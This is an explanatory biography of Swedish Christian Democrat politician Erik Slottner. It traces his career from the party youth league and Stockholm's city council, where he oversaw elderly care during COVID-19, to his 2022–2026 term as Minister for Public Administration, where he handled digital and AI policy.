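# Erik Slottner: from Stockholm city politics to Sweden's Minister for Public Administration, 2022–2026

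## The offices he held and his rise in the Christian Democrats

Erik Slottner (born 1980) is a Swedish politician of the Christian Democrats (Kristdemokraterna, KD), one of the smaller parties of the Swedish centre-right. He was Minister for Public Administration from October 2022 to December 2026, and his responsibilities included digital policy. Before that he sat on Stockholm's city council for fifteen years and led his party's members there for eight of them. He joined the party's staff in his early twenties, and every post on his official CV is political.

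The table follows the Government Offices of Sweden's *CV Erik Slottner* (2023), except for his months in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. Those dates come from the Riksdag's register of members, *Erik Slottner (ChrDem)*. His time as minister ended when a new government took office on 4 December 2026. The magazine Land's *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026) lists the new ministers and includes neither Slottner nor a Minister for Public Administration.

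| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Political adviser, KD's Riksdag office |
| 2004–2005 | Chair, Young Christian Democrats |
| 2005–2009 | Political adviser, KD's Riksdag office |
| 2007–2022 | Substitute, later member, Stockholm City Council |
| 2010–2014 | Deputy group leader for KD in Stockholm |
| 2014–2022 | Group leader for KD in Stockholm |
| 5 February – 24 September 2018 | Substitute member of the Riksdag |
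| 2018–2022 | City commissioner for elderly care and public safety, Stockholm |
| 18 October 2022 – 4 December 2026 | Minister for Public Administration, Ministry of Finance |

Several of Slottner's posts overlapped. This is normal in Sweden, where most local councillors serve part-time and earn their living from other jobs. For some years, Slottner worked at the party's office in parliament.

### A small party that governs in coalitions

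Lewi Pethrus, a leader of the Swedish Pentecostal movement, founded KD in 1964. The party first won a seat in the Riksdag in 1985, through an electoral pact with the Centre Party, and first entered government in 1991. Alf Svensson led it for three decades, until April 2004. Göran Hägglund succeeded him, and Ebba Busch has led the party since 2015.

KD has never been large. It had 19 seats before the September 2026 election, according to the Riksdag's *The Christian Democrats*. A party needs 4 per cent of the national vote to be sure of seats, and KD has often been close enough to that threshold to make its survival a campaign issue. Its influence comes from coalitions, where a few seats can matter a great deal. The government of December 2026, for example, is a minority coalition of the Moderates, the Centre Party, KD and the Liberals, which together have 136 seats, according to Xinhua's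 *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026). KD nevertheless received five ministerial posts, the Finnish newspaper Demokraatti reported in *Ruotsi sai uuden porvarihallituksen* (2026), and Busch became foreign minister.

An ambitious Christian Democrat has few seats to win but also few rivals. When the party governs, it has to fill its share of cabinet posts from a small circle of experienced people.

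### City commissioners and ministers

Voters elect the 101 members of Stockholm's city council every four years, on the same day they elect the Riksdag. Each party's members form a group, and the group leader speaks and negotiates for it. This is a party office that gives the leader a say over how the group votes and, if the party belongs to the governing majority, over what the majority agrees on. It does not by itself put the leader in charge of any part of the city's administration.

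The council elects city commissioners (*borgarråd*), who work full time. Each commissioner from the governing majority is responsible for one area of the city's work, such as schools or elderly care, and prepares proposals that the council or the city's executive board decides on. The opposition parties also have commissioners, but these do not run an area. Slottner was both group leader and commissioner from 2018 to 2022. His English CV lists the commissioner post as "Vice Mayor", which can mislead a reader who pictures a single mayor with a deputy.

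Swedish ministers also have less personal power than ministers in many other countries, who run a department and sign its decisions. Under Sweden's constitution, the government decides as a body, at a meeting where at least five ministers must be present. The responsible minister has officials prepare the matter, presents it at the meeting and defends the decision in the Riksdag afterwards.

Ministers also have limited power over government agencies, the state bodies that carry out policy. If an agency denies someone a benefit, for example, neither the minister, the cabinet nor the Riksdag may order it to change its decision. The applicant has to appeal, usually to an administrative court. The government can change the general conditions an agency works under by setting its tasks and budget, issuing ordinances, appointing its head and proposing new laws. Swedes call a breach of this boundary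 *ministerstyre*, "ministerial rule", and it is a serious accusation.

Slottner did not head a ministry either. When Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson presented his first cabinet, The Local's *Here are the new ministers in Sweden's next government* (2022) listed three ministers at the Ministry of Finance: Elisabeth Svantesson for finance, Niklas Wykman for financial markets and Slottner for public administration. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to credit or blame him personally for a reform from those years, because he had usually prepared and argued for something that the government then decided together.

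### The youth league

Slottner studied political science at Linköping University from 2001 to 2003. The Swedish version of his CV, Regeringskansliet's *CV Erik Slottner* (2023), specifies that he began the master's programme, but neither it nor the English version lists a degree. In 2003 he took a first, short job as a political adviser at KD's Riksdag office. A year later he was chair of the party's youth organisation, the Young Christian Democrats (KDU).

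He took over from Jakob Forssmed as chair of the league in 2004 and handed over to Ella Bohlin in 2005. His term was short, as most chairs have stayed for two or three years. The party also changed leaders in April 2004, when Hägglund replaced Svensson, who had led KD for 31 years.

The encyclopedia article *Young Christian Democrats (Sweden)* describes the league's outlook as partly national conservative, citing a newspaper editorial of 8 May 2005 headlined "KDU skämmer ut sig", roughly "KDU disgraces itself". Bohlin succeeded Slottner as chair that year, so the editorial writer could have had either of them in mind, and it would be unfair to infer Slottner's own opinions from the headline.

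Several chairs of the youth league later rose to senior posts. Svensson chaired it before he led the party. Stefan Attefall, chair from 1986 to 1989, became Minister for Public Administration and Housing in 2010, so Slottner was not the first former youth chair to hold that portfolio for KD. Forssmed reached the final round of the party's 2015 search for a new leader. He then dropped out, and the nominating committee settled on Busch, as The Local's *Young political leader picked by Christian Democrats* (2015) reported. Forssmed later served as minister for social affairs in the same cabinet as Slottner. Nike Örbrink, chair from 2020 to 2023, succeeded Slottner as group leader in Stockholm.

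Not everyone on the list rose within KD. Charlie Weimers, who followed Bohlin, left for the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party. Having been chair also did not guarantee later office. Land's list of ministers for December 2026 includes Forssmed and Örbrink but not Slottner. Still, a year as chair made Slottner, then 24 and without a degree, known to the people who would hand out the party's posts over the next two decades.

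### Adviser in parliament

In 2005 Slottner returned to the Riksdag office and stayed for four years. Political advisers there gather facts for the party's elected members, draft motions (proposals from members rather than the government) and prepare speeches and questions. The office is a good place to learn how parliament works, but the advisers' work is anonymous because the members sign the finished texts. None of the party documents from these years can be attributed to Slottner in particular, though they show the work going on around him.

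When Slottner started, KD was in opposition and preparing for the 2006 election. In October 2005 the party council adopted Kristdemokraterna's *Valplattform 2006* (2005), which was meant to set the campaign's themes before a manifesto with concrete demands. It started with the aim of a society that holds no one back and leaves no one behind. Family policy was central. In *Utgiftsområde 12 Ekonomisk trygghet för familjer och barn*, a motion from the 2005/06 parliamentary year, Hägglund wanted parents to have control over their time with their children and attacked what he saw as growing attempts to steer all families towards one way of life.

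In a motion from the same year, Kristdemokraterna also argued that eleven years of Social Democratic government had left elderly care with serious failings. The party wanted to broaden the subject into *seniorpolitik* ("senior policy"), which would cover healthy ageing, older people's contributions and relations between the generations as well as care. Thirteen years later, Slottner became the city commissioner responsible for elderly care in Stockholm, taking on one of his party's old causes.

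On other questions KD stood apart from nearly everyone else. At a debate during Stockholm Pride in August 2006, the audience booed Hägglund, whose party opposed same-sex marriage and adoption by gay couples. According to The Local's *Hägglund booed at Pride festival* (2006), he was the only party leader there who did not give the audience the answers it wanted. The next month KD and three other centre-right parties won the election and formed a government under Fredrik Reinfeldt, which made Slottner's employers part of the governing majority. For his remaining three years as an adviser, Slottner worked for people who had to support compromises as well as make demands.

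By 2009, his last year in the office, Slottner was building a career in Stockholm. Hägglund tried a sharper tone that year. In two summer speeches, he presented KD as the voice of *verklighetens folk*, "the people of the real world", who did not want a politically correct cultural elite in Stockholm to run their lives.

### Into the city council, and eight months in the Riksdag

He had joined Stockholm's city council in 2007 as a substitute, filling in when a regular member was away. He later became a regular member, but both CVs list the two roles together without dating the change. In 2010, a year after leaving the Riksdag office, he became deputy leader of the KD group, and in 2014 he succeeded Ewa Samuelsson as its leader.

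He was still group leader when he sat in the Riksdag for the City of Stockholm from 5 February to 24 September 2018, again as a substitute. When a Swedish member of parliament goes on longer leave, the next candidate on the party's list takes the seat, with full voting rights. From his second day, Slottner was also an extra deputy member of the Committee on the Labour Market and of the Committee on European Union Affairs, which the government must consult before it negotiates in Brussels. Deputies may attend and speak, but they vote only when a regular member is absent and they take that member's place.

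Most of the Riksdag's records of his spring there concern the labour market. They list under his name the chamber's debates on integration, on 7 March, and on the working environment, on 8 March. A Social Democratic–Green minority government was in office, and the opposition had the votes to send it instructions on both subjects. On integration, the Riksdag called for stricter conditions on the allowance for newly arrived immigrants, with larger deductions for those who missed language teaching and similar activities without good reason. On the working environment, it wanted the work environment authority to handle tip-offs better and preventive work to become easier for employers.

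On the day of that second debate, Slottner sent a written question to Ylva Johansson, the minister for employment and integration, about regional work environment representatives. These are safety representatives whom trade unions appoint to cover many small workplaces. He began from the employers' side, writing that most companies work well towards the good working environment the law requires and that employers already have far-reaching responsibility for it.

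He also co-signed two motions led by party colleagues. Caroline Szyber was first signatory of a motion for the Riksdag to reject a proposal that would let unmarried cohabiting couples adopt. Aron Modig, another former chair of the youth league, led a motion for the government to follow up the effects of new rules on where municipalities place unaccompanied refugee children. The Riksdag voted down all nine points of Szyber's motion and the single point of Modig's. Opposition parties' motions usually fail, so these defeats reveal little about Slottner's skill as a parliamentarian.

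His service ended when the Riksdag elected in September 2018 convened. The register shows no later term, although some older encyclopedia entries list him as a member after that year. He returned to Stockholm's city hall, where he became a city commissioner in 2018.

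## Leading the party in Stockholm and running elderly care and public safety

### In opposition from 2014

Slottner took over the KD group in 2014, the year the party lost power in Stockholm. KD had governed the city for the two previous terms as part of the Alliance, the centre-right parties that also formed Reinfeldt's national government. The election gave the left a majority, and Clara Lindblom of the Left Party became commissioner for elderly care.

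An opposition group in the city council decides very little, but it can present a complete budget, and these budgets are a good guide to what Slottner's group wanted. In its budget for 2015, Kristdemokraterna defended the Alliance's record, citing a rise in teachers' pay of more than 7,000 kronor a month, homework help available to every pupil, and over 30,000 new homes in the city. The party had been a small partner in the Alliance majority, so it can claim only part of the credit.

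Elderly care took up about eight pages of the counter-budget for 2017. Kristdemokraterna proposed a housing guarantee, easier choice between providers and a more generous assessment of who needs home care. Other headings covered food, loneliness, visits by young people and the development of technology. The party gave the subject about as much space in the counter-budget for 2018, the last before the election.

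### The coalition of 2018

On 15 October 2018, three weeks after Slottner left the Riksdag, the city council elected him as one of ten commissioners from a new majority. The Green Party had broken with the left and joined the Moderates, the Liberals, the Centre Party and KD in a coalition they called green-blue. The Moderates had three posts, the Liberals, the Greens and the Centre Party two each, and KD one, which went to Slottner, its group leader. In their newsletter *Ny majoritet i Stockholms stad*, the three Moderate commissioners welcomed a stable majority that did not depend on the Sweden Democrats (König Jerlmyr, Larsson and Wedin, 2018).

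His title was *äldre- och trygghetsborgarråd*. *Trygghet*, usually translated as safety or security, also includes whether people feel safe, so the safety part of his job covered more than crime.

About 149,000 Stockholmers were over 65 in 2020. Some 13,000 had home care and just over 5,000 were entitled to a place in a nursing home, according to Stålö, Ruzicka Nilsson and colleagues (2021), in *Fördjupad analys av äldreomsorg*, a review the city commissioned from the consultancy Governo. Thirteen district councils assessed who needed help and ran the city's own services. The elderly committee, with its own administration, wrote citywide guidelines, followed up the results and managed the contracts with private companies. It also worked with the city's executive board to prepare strategic matters such as the planning of new nursing homes, according to Stockholms stad's *Äldreomsorgens årsrapport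 2021*.

Private companies ran 101 of the 141 nursing homes in the city's system. The city ran 26 itself and paid contractors to run the other 14. The residents' doctors worked for organisations approved by Region Stockholm, the county's health authority. A commissioner could propose rules and funding for this system, but people who did not work for the city provided much of the daily care.

### Loneliness, housing and home care

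On 7 May 2019 Slottner debated with Lindblom, by then an opposition commissioner, in a full tent in Kungsträdgården, a park in central Stockholm. Slottner named loneliness, housing and home care as causes close to his heart, according to *Bygg mer för äldre!*, an account by SPF Seniorerna, the pensioners' organisation whose district chair led the debate.

He wanted to counter loneliness with better food and more places to meet, preferably over a meal. He also mentioned visits by young people to elderly care, which KD had proposed in opposition, in its counter-budget for 2017, and which had since received funding. In home care, he wanted a simpler assessment of needs and staff who spoke better Swedish. He said the assessment should perhaps also be more generous, which his party had demanded outright in opposition.

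Slottner and Lindblom agreed that the city had to build more nursing homes, sheltered housing and ordinary flats, and that elderly care needed more money. But building was difficult because land was scarce, neighbours complained, and the elderly administration's forecasts of what the city would need often failed to reach the officials planning construction.

Construction funding was also in dispute. The board of the city's group of companies had proposed taking a 40 million kronor dividend from Micasa, the municipal company that builds and owns housing for older people. Critics warned in Stockholms stad's *Utlåtande Rotel VII*, on a case registered in 2018, that this would weaken the company's finances just as it needed to build nursing homes at the planned pace up to 2040.

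In 2020 the city drew up an action plan to make Stockholm "age-friendly". Stockholms stad's plan, *Handlingsplan för en äldrevänlig stad*, applied to every committee and municipal company. It adopted the goal, from the city's long-term vision, that no older person should be lonely or isolated against their will. This was the first of the causes Slottner had named in Kungsträdgården. That vision is for 2040, so it would be unreasonable to judge the goal by what happened before he left in 2022.

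In 2020, Slottner also responded to a government inquiry on digital aids in elderly care, including for people who can no longer fully decide for themselves. The inquiry proposed that licensed care staff and the city's needs assessors should decide for them, and added that this did not rule out taking relatives' wishes into account. In an opinion signed on 19 August, Slottner (2020) argued that staff should always ask relatives or a legal representative before deciding, because staff who also provide the care may find it hard to look only to the person's own interests. The professionals would still make the final decision. He did not object to the technology itself in the opinion.

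### The pandemic in the nursing homes

COVID-19 reached Stockholm's nursing homes in the spring of 2020, about eighteen months after Slottner became commissioner. The city director, a senior official, set the general direction of the response together with a central crisis team. A political crisis committee also took decisions, and Region Stockholm was responsible for testing. Stålö and colleagues interviewed 118 people about how this worked, but they aimed to help the city learn rather than to apportion blame. It is therefore difficult to say which decisions were Slottner's own.

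The elderly administration issued a preparedness plan on 10 March. The city's policy was to follow the national expert agencies, which caused trouble early on because they were concentrating on hospitals and advice to the general public. Stockholm asked the Public Health Agency for guidance on elderly care and got little. Stålö and colleagues write that the city became "somewhat passive" while it waited. Some of their interviewees thought the city could have stopped visits sooner, or foreseen a large outbreak and added nurses in time. A national ban on visits took effect on 1 April (Storsthlm, *Covid-19 på särskilda boenden och hemtjänst i Stockholms län*, 2020).

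By the last week of April, 350 residents in 60 of the city's homes had the virus at the same time. Only two of the 141 nursing homes avoided it between March 2020 and February 2021. By 6 June 2021, 1,724 people in Stockholm had died of COVID-19 according to their death certificates. Of these, 692 had lived in nursing homes or other special housing, and 465 had received home care.

These shares were close to the averages for the county and the country. This is a weaker defence of the city than it may seem, because a normal share of deaths among nursing-home residents doesn't show how great each resident's risk was compared with other cities. Stålö and colleagues thought general spread in society was probably the most important single cause. If so, the city could have reduced the damage but hardly have prevented it.

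They also found weaknesses in the city's own work. At first there was too little protective equipment, and staff knew too little about basic hygiene. The city quickly set up a central unit to buy and distribute equipment, and the homes generally had some when they needed it, though not always of an approved standard. Testing of staff started late. Contact tracing in the homes began in earnest only at the end of June, when the region issued a routine for it. They thought earlier and wider testing would probably have reduced the spread, but testing was the region's responsibility.

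Medical care in the nursing homes drew some of the harshest criticism. In March and April, doctors made most of their assessments remotely, usually by telephone with a nurse, to avoid carrying the virus between homes. This worked fairly well when the doctor knew the patient, but less well for new residents. *Researchers*, the research institute SNS's account of interviews with nursing-home staff in Stockholm, adds that the region's decision not to prioritise older people for hospital care may have exposed residents to medical risks.

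The national care inspectorate, IVO, examined the regions that autumn. It found that residents and relatives had not received information about treatment or taken part in decisions, according to Stockholms stad's *Lägesbild 27 november 2020* (2020), one of the city's weekly situation reports. Decisions about end-of-life care had not followed the rules, and the medical records were too poor to show how doctors had treated patients. Across the country, one patient in five had received no individual assessment by a doctor, SPF Seniorerna's *Stora brister i äldrevården* reported.

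By then the second wave had arrived. On 11 November Stockholm again banned visits to its nursing homes and began trying rapid tests on staff, according to Reuters' *Stockholm rushes to stem nursing home COVID surge with visit ban* (2020). At the end of the month 191 residents in 43 homes had the virus, a little over half the number in April.

In December the Corona Commission, appointed by the government to examine Sweden's response, published its report on elderly care. More than 7,000 people had died nationally. Government of Sweden's *Summary of SOU 2020:80 Elderly care during the pandemic* (2020) reports that almost nine in ten were 70 or older, and that half of those had lived in residential care. The commission judged that the strategy of protecting older people had failed. According to Stockholms stad's *Lägesbild 18 december 2020* (2020), the commission found that long-standing structural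 faults had left elderly care badly prepared, that the measures were late and insufficient, and that several parties shared responsibility for not correcting the faults.

The opposition in Stockholm wanted to know how much of this was the city's fault. It focused mainly on cohort care, in which the staff who look after infected residents do not also look after healthy ones. The crisis committee tightened its cohort care requirements only towards the end of April 2020. After Swedish Radio reported serious failings at one home, Karin Wanngård, the Social Democrats' leading opposition commissioner, asked IVO to investigate cohort care across the city. In a press release, the Stockholm Social Democrats asked why clear decisions had taken nearly two months and what the city had known about private homes. The charge of delay is stronger than the general complaint about deaths because it concerns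 a decision the city could make itself.

City officials answered the Governo review in June 2021. In Stockholms stad's *Fördjupad analys av äldreomsorgen* (2021), the secretariat in charge of the evaluation agreed that roles had been unclear and that the city needed better analysis in a crisis, but it saw no need for the temporary central unit the consultants had suggested. It also hesitated over their proposal for more nurses on evenings and weekends, because nurses might do more good in the daytime, when they can lead and train other staff. Emergency stocks were already under study, as the city's 2021 budget had instructed the executive board to look into them.

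### Public safety

The police in Sweden are a state agency, so a city commissioner for public safety does not command them. A city works on safety mainly through its streets, housing, schools and social services, and other commissioners in the green-blue coalition were responsible for most of these. Jan Jönsson of the Liberals had social services, for example, and Dennis Wedin of the Moderates had housing. Joakim Larsson, who was responsible for urban planning, described safety as an integral part of that field, according to König Jerlmyr and colleagues. Slottner was therefore answerable for public safety, although it depended heavily on his colleagues' work.

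His party, Kristdemokraterna, credited the coalition with taking extensive measures against growing insecurity and making the city safer in its programme for the next city election, *KD:s kommunpolitiska valprogram för Stockholm 2022* (2022).

Wanngård, who led the city after that election, disagreed. In *Svar på Interpellation av Jan Jönsson (L) till finansborgarrådet Karin Wanngård (S)*, Wanngård (2024) said the new red-green majority had shifted safety work towards prevention and given the districts' social services more money. Jönsson had asked about Skärholmen, a south-western suburb where the city had launched a joint effort by its administrations and companies in 2015, while KD was in opposition. Wanngård argued that local and national politicians had ignored the outer suburbs for far too long.

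Both accounts come from politicians with a stake in whether Stockholm became safer under Slottner, so they are poor evidence on that question. They do suggest a real disagreement over how much of the work should be preventive.

### Handing over to Nike Örbrink

The green-blue coalition lost its majority in the city in the 2022 election, while the centre-right won power nationally. Slottner joined the cabinet on 18 October, and Nike Örbrink took over as KD's group leader.

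On the same day, the city's auditors considered a report on staffing, skills and leadership in the nursing homes. The pandemic had exposed weaknesses, including in staffing and medical skills. The auditors judged overall that the city had begun to take measures, according to Stadsrevisionen's *Förutsättningar för en äldreomsorg med hög kvalitet* (2022). That is a weak endorsement after four years, though the pandemic had taken up much of that time.

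Örbrink kept much of the same programme in opposition. In its budget proposal for 2024, which Örbrink signed, the Kristdemokraterna group called for more work against loneliness, more housing where older people can meet, and attention to their needs in everything from housing policy to sport.

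## Minister for Public Administration: appointment, powers and departure

### A government with a majority of three

Sweden elected a new Riksdag on 11 September 2022, the same day Slottner's coalition lost Stockholm. The Moderates, the Sweden Democrats, KD and the Liberals together won 176 of the 349 seats, three more than the other four parties. They spent about a month negotiating the Tidö Agreement. Under the agreement, the Moderates, KD and the Liberals formed a government led by Ulf Kristersson, and the Sweden Democrats supported it from outside in return for influence over policy.

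The three governing parties held only 103 seats in the Riksdag, so Slottner and his colleagues needed the Sweden Democrats' 73 votes, or help from the opposition, to pass anything.

KD brought 19 seats to the coalition and received six ministerial posts. The prime minister formally appoints all ministers, but in a Swedish coalition each party's leader normally chooses that party's ministers. Slottner, aged 42, succeeded the Social Democrat Ida Karkiainen on 18 October. His fifteen years on Stockholm's city council made him a natural choice for a post that dealt with local government, and he had already shared power there with four other parties.

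KD had also held the post whenever the party was in government and the post existed. Before Attefall, Inger Davidson had held it from 1991 to 1994.

### Five subjects in one portfolio

Slottner was responsible for municipalities and regions, public procurement, central government administration, digital policy and consumer affairs. The Government Offices of Sweden lists central government administration and consumer policy among the Ministry of Finance's main tasks, alongside taxes, financial markets and economic policy.

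Digital policy was the least expected part of Slottner's portfolio. In *New government, new opportunities but no minister for digitalization*, Christina Ramm-Ericson (2022) of TechSverige, the trade association for Sweden's technology companies, noted that for the first time in many years the country had no explicit minister for digitalisation. She wrote that the government had given Slottner the subject in its first statements, but that some of it might go to Andreas Carlson, the infrastructure minister. Technology companies had an obvious interest in having their own minister, but it was fair to point out that digital policy now had to compete with four other subjects for one minister's time.

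Local government was the part of the portfolio closest to Slottner's earlier work. Sweden's 290 municipalities run schools and elderly care, its 21 regions run most health care, and both levy their own income tax. The constitution protects their self-government, so a minister influences them mainly through legislation and state grants.

Incomes and needs vary greatly between municipalities. A national equalisation system moves money towards those with a weak tax base or with high costs they cannot avoid, for example because they have many children or long distances to cover. Any change to the formula benefits some municipalities at the expense of others, and those that lose can usually calculate exactly how much. This was awkward for a Christian Democrat from Stockholm, because the capital pays into the system but KD does best in smaller places. In the 2026 election the party won 10.2 per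 cent in the Jönköping constituency and 3.9 per cent in the city of Stockholm.

Slottner was responsible for the rules that public bodies follow when they buy goods and services, but he did not choose the suppliers. Much of this law comes from the EU, which limits what a Swedish government can change by itself. His work on consumer affairs overlapped with that of Niklas Wykman, the minister for financial markets. Expensive consumer loans, for example, strain household budgets and also raise the question of which companies should be allowed to lend.

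### How the minister could get things done

A large reform in Sweden usually starts with an inquiry. The government appoints an expert or a committee, often with members from several parties, and writes the terms of reference. After the inquiry publishes its proposals, the government invites agencies, municipalities and organisations to comment. Before he became minister, Slottner answered one such invitation on behalf of Stockholm, with a 2020 opinion on digital aids in elderly care.

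Officials then draft a bill. The Council on Legislation, a group of senior judges, examines many important bills before the government adopts the final text and the Riksdag votes. The whole process often takes two or three years, so a minister with a four-year term can expect to finish some reforms that a predecessor began and leave others for a successor.

Slottner could argue for grants to municipalities or more funding for an agency, but his proposals had to fit into the budget bill that the government presented each autumn. Finance minister Elisabeth Svantesson led the work on the bill, which needed the Sweden Democrats' agreement.

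Once the Riksdag has passed the budget, the government sends each agency a *regleringsbrev*, or appropriation directions, setting out how much the agency may spend, what it should achieve and what it must report. It can also contain special assignments. It is quicker to issue than a law because the government can decide on it alone, but it applies only to state agencies.

### Reorganising the agencies and changing their heads' terms

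Sweden has more than 300 government agencies, and some arguably overlap. Two examples in Slottner's own field were the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS), which supervised electronic communications and post, and the Agency for Digital Government (Digg), which supported digitalisation in public bodies. In late 2025 the government decided to merge them.

TechSverige, which had long asked for clear and unified responsibility for digital issues, welcomed the decision. Pia Högset, its economic policy expert, expected more coordinated work in close collaboration with business. But the association warned that the new agency would need a mandate and resources, according to TechSverige's *The government's decision to merge PTS and Digg strengthens the work* (2025). The main difficulty with mergers is that the number of agencies falls at once but the tasks remain, and staff may spend a year or more reorganising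 before anyone outside notices an improvement.

Slottner's last initiative before the election concerned departure terms for agency heads. On 3 September 2026 he invited journalists to a press conference on changes to these terms with Benjamin Dousa, the minister for international development cooperation and foreign trade, according to Regeringskansliet's *Pressträff om ändrade avgångsvillkor för myndighetschefer* (2026).

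The terms matter because the government normally appoints an agency head for six years and has limited means to dismiss one early. It can move the person to another state post, sometimes one with much less to do. Generous terms can be expensive and are hard to defend to taxpayers when an agency has performed badly. But they can also protect independence, since an agency head who risks losing everything in a dispute with a minister may be less willing to give unwelcome advice.

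The timing was poor for this kind of reform. The press conference came ten days before the election and two weeks before the government was discharged. Anything that still needed a political decision would probably have to wait for the next cabinet.

### The election of 2026 and eleven weeks as caretaker

The election on 13 September 2026 exactly reversed the 2022 result. The four opposition parties won 176 seats and the four parties behind the Tidö Agreement won 173, although KD gained three seats with 6.2 per cent of the vote.

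Kristersson asked to be discharged on 17 September, and the speaker of the Riksdag discharged him and all the other ministers. They stayed on as a caretaker government (Regeringskansliet, *Statsministern leder en övergångsregering*, 2026), and Slottner remained minister for another eleven weeks. By convention, a caretaker government handles current and urgent business and avoids controversial new proposals, so he had little room to start anything new.

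The opposition had a majority but could not agree on a government. The Left Party refused to support any government that excluded it, and the Centre Party refused to accept Left Party ministers. The Riksdag rejected two candidates for prime minister, first Magdalena Andersson, the Social Democratic leader, and then Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, the Centre Party leader. On 29 November the Centre Party's council voted to join a coalition with Kristersson instead. Thand Ringqvist called this coalition her party's "third choice", according to Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026), but said that it offered better conditions for businesses and a faster green transition. Andersson thought the Centre Party should have kept its campaign promises.

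The Riksdag voted the next day. Kristersson received 127 votes in favour and 158 against, with 63 abstentions and one member absent. The speaker's candidate for prime minister fails only if more than half of all members, at least 175, vote no.

Riksdagen's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026) gives the votes by party:

| Party | Yes | No | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
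| Social Democrats | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderates | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden Democrats | 0 | 0 | 61 | 1 |
| Left Party | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre Party | 16 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Christian Democrats | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green Party | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Liberals | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kristersson needed the Centre Party to change sides, because if all 25 of its members had voted no, there would have been 176 votes against him, just enough to stop him. The Sweden Democrats could also have stopped him by voting no. They had demanded seats in the next government but dropped that demand, which made it easier for the Centre Party to join, the political scientist Johannes Lindvall said in ABC News' *Sweden’s parliament hands Kristersson a new term after the Center Party* (2026). The new government may still need the Sweden Democrats' votes to pass legislation.

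### A cabinet without Slottner

The new cabinet took office on 4 December. It included five Centre Party ministers but was only one minister larger than the old one, so each of the other three parties had fewer posts than before. KD went from six to five despite its gains in the election.

Ebba Busch, Jakob Forssmed and Peter Kullgren stayed on with new titles. Slottner, Carlson and Elisabet Lann, the health care minister, left. KD's two newcomers, who joined the same day, were Tobias Karlström, minister for civil defence, and Nike Örbrink, minister for children and sport. Örbrink had succeeded Slottner in Stockholm.

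Neither Land's list of ministers nor columnist Viggo Cavling's report from the presentation gives a reason for Slottner's departure. The smaller number of posts is part of the background but cannot explain why he in particular had to leave, since KD still had room for two new people.

The title of *civilminister* lapsed when he left, and the Ministry of Finance now has two ministers instead of three. The change need not be permanent, because governments have abolished and revived the title several times since it was created in 1840, last reviving it in 2010.

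Responsibility for artificial intelligence went to Thand Ringqvist, who became minister for business and deputy prime minister. According to *Nya näringsministern* (Cavling, 2026), she considers AI the government's most important issue, on a par with cutting emissions, and wants it to influence all of the cabinet's work. As a party leader and deputy prime minister, she is in a much stronger position to pursue the subject than Slottner was as the third minister at the Ministry of Finance.

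It is less clear who took over responsibility for municipalities, state administration, procurement and consumer affairs. If these areas remain at the Ministry of Finance, either Svantesson or Wykman must be responsible for them. Wykman has already taken on the state-owned companies.

On the day Slottner left, the government appointed 23 state secretaries, several of whom had worked in the Government Offices before, according to Regeringskansliet (2026). Carlson took one of these posts, under Busch at the Ministry for Foreign Affairs. No new position for Slottner was publicly known the day after the change of government.

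## His work and public statements on digitalisation and artificial intelligence

Slottner said in his official CV from the Government Offices of Sweden that his aim for digitalisation was to improve services for citizens and make government agencies more efficient. Digital policy was one of his five areas of responsibility but took about half his time, according to the consultancy HiQ's account of a podcast interview with him, *Digitalization, AI and the Future of Sweden*. His slides for a press conference in June 2025 gave his title as *digitaliseringsminister* (minister for digitalisation), a post that did not formally exist.

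Sweden already had an AI policy when Slottner took office. An earlier government had adopted a national approach to AI in 2018, and the digital agency Digg had carried out government AI assignments since then, according to Digg's *Redovisning av myndighetens arbete med artificiell intelligens* (2025). Slottner's years in office mainly added money, shared resources and many more instructions to agencies.

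### The AI Commission and the first guidelines

In December 2023 the government appointed an AI Commission to propose how Sweden could develop and use more AI. Its chair, the businessman Carl-Henric Svanberg, handed its 75 proposals to Slottner a year later at a press conference that Kristersson also attended, according to the Ministry of Finance's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government* (2024).

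Public employees could already paste a citizen's personal details into a chatbot. Without waiting for the commission, the government therefore asked Digg and the privacy authority, IMY, to write guidelines on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The agencies delivered them on 20 January 2025. The guidelines cover information security, ethics and data protection.

The commission's own proposals progressed more slowly. In June 2025 TechSverige supported many of them but wanted the government to go "from words to action" (TechSverige, *The government has received the roadmap and consultation responses*, 2025). In November Rashid Farivar, a Sweden Democrat, asked Slottner which of the 75 proposals the government had started or completed, which it was still preparing and which it considered less urgent. Farivar thought Sweden had fallen behind, citing international rankings (Riksdagen,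 *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige*).

Slottner replied to Farivar on 26 November in *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige* (Finansdepartementet, 2025). He listed research funding, the digitalisation strategy and new budget money, and said that the Government Offices were working on many other questions. He answered only in part, because he gave no count and named no proposal that the government had set aside.

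### The digitalisation strategy, electronic identity and data sharing

The government adopted a digitalisation strategy for 2025–2030 in May 2025. It drew partly on the AI Commission's conclusions and included AI assignments to agencies and the guidance on generative AI.

Electronic identity was an older problem. Most Swedes log in to public services with BankID, a private system run by a company owned by banks. It works well for people with a Swedish bank account, but it excludes some people without one and makes the state dependent on a private system. In October 2023 an inquiry proposed that the state issue its own electronic identity at the highest security level. EU law added some urgency by requiring every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet around the end of 2026.

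Slottner more visibly took personal charge of data sharing. Swedish agencies hold much information, but secrecy and privacy rules limit what they may share with one another, and their computer systems often cannot exchange it. On 18 June 2025 he presented an inquiry into privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation analyse data while revealing less about the people in it, for example by replacing names with codes or producing artificial records with the same statistical patterns. His reasons in *Integritetsbevarande metoder* included fighting crime, better welfare services and smarter AI.

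He later told Farivar that the government was prepared to go further here than the AI Commission, which had mainly wanted research and guidance. The inquiry was to prepare for actual use, with shared services and draft legislation. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, the government also planned to propose a law in 2026 that would set common technical requirements for data sharing.

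### Half a billion kronor a year and an AI workshop

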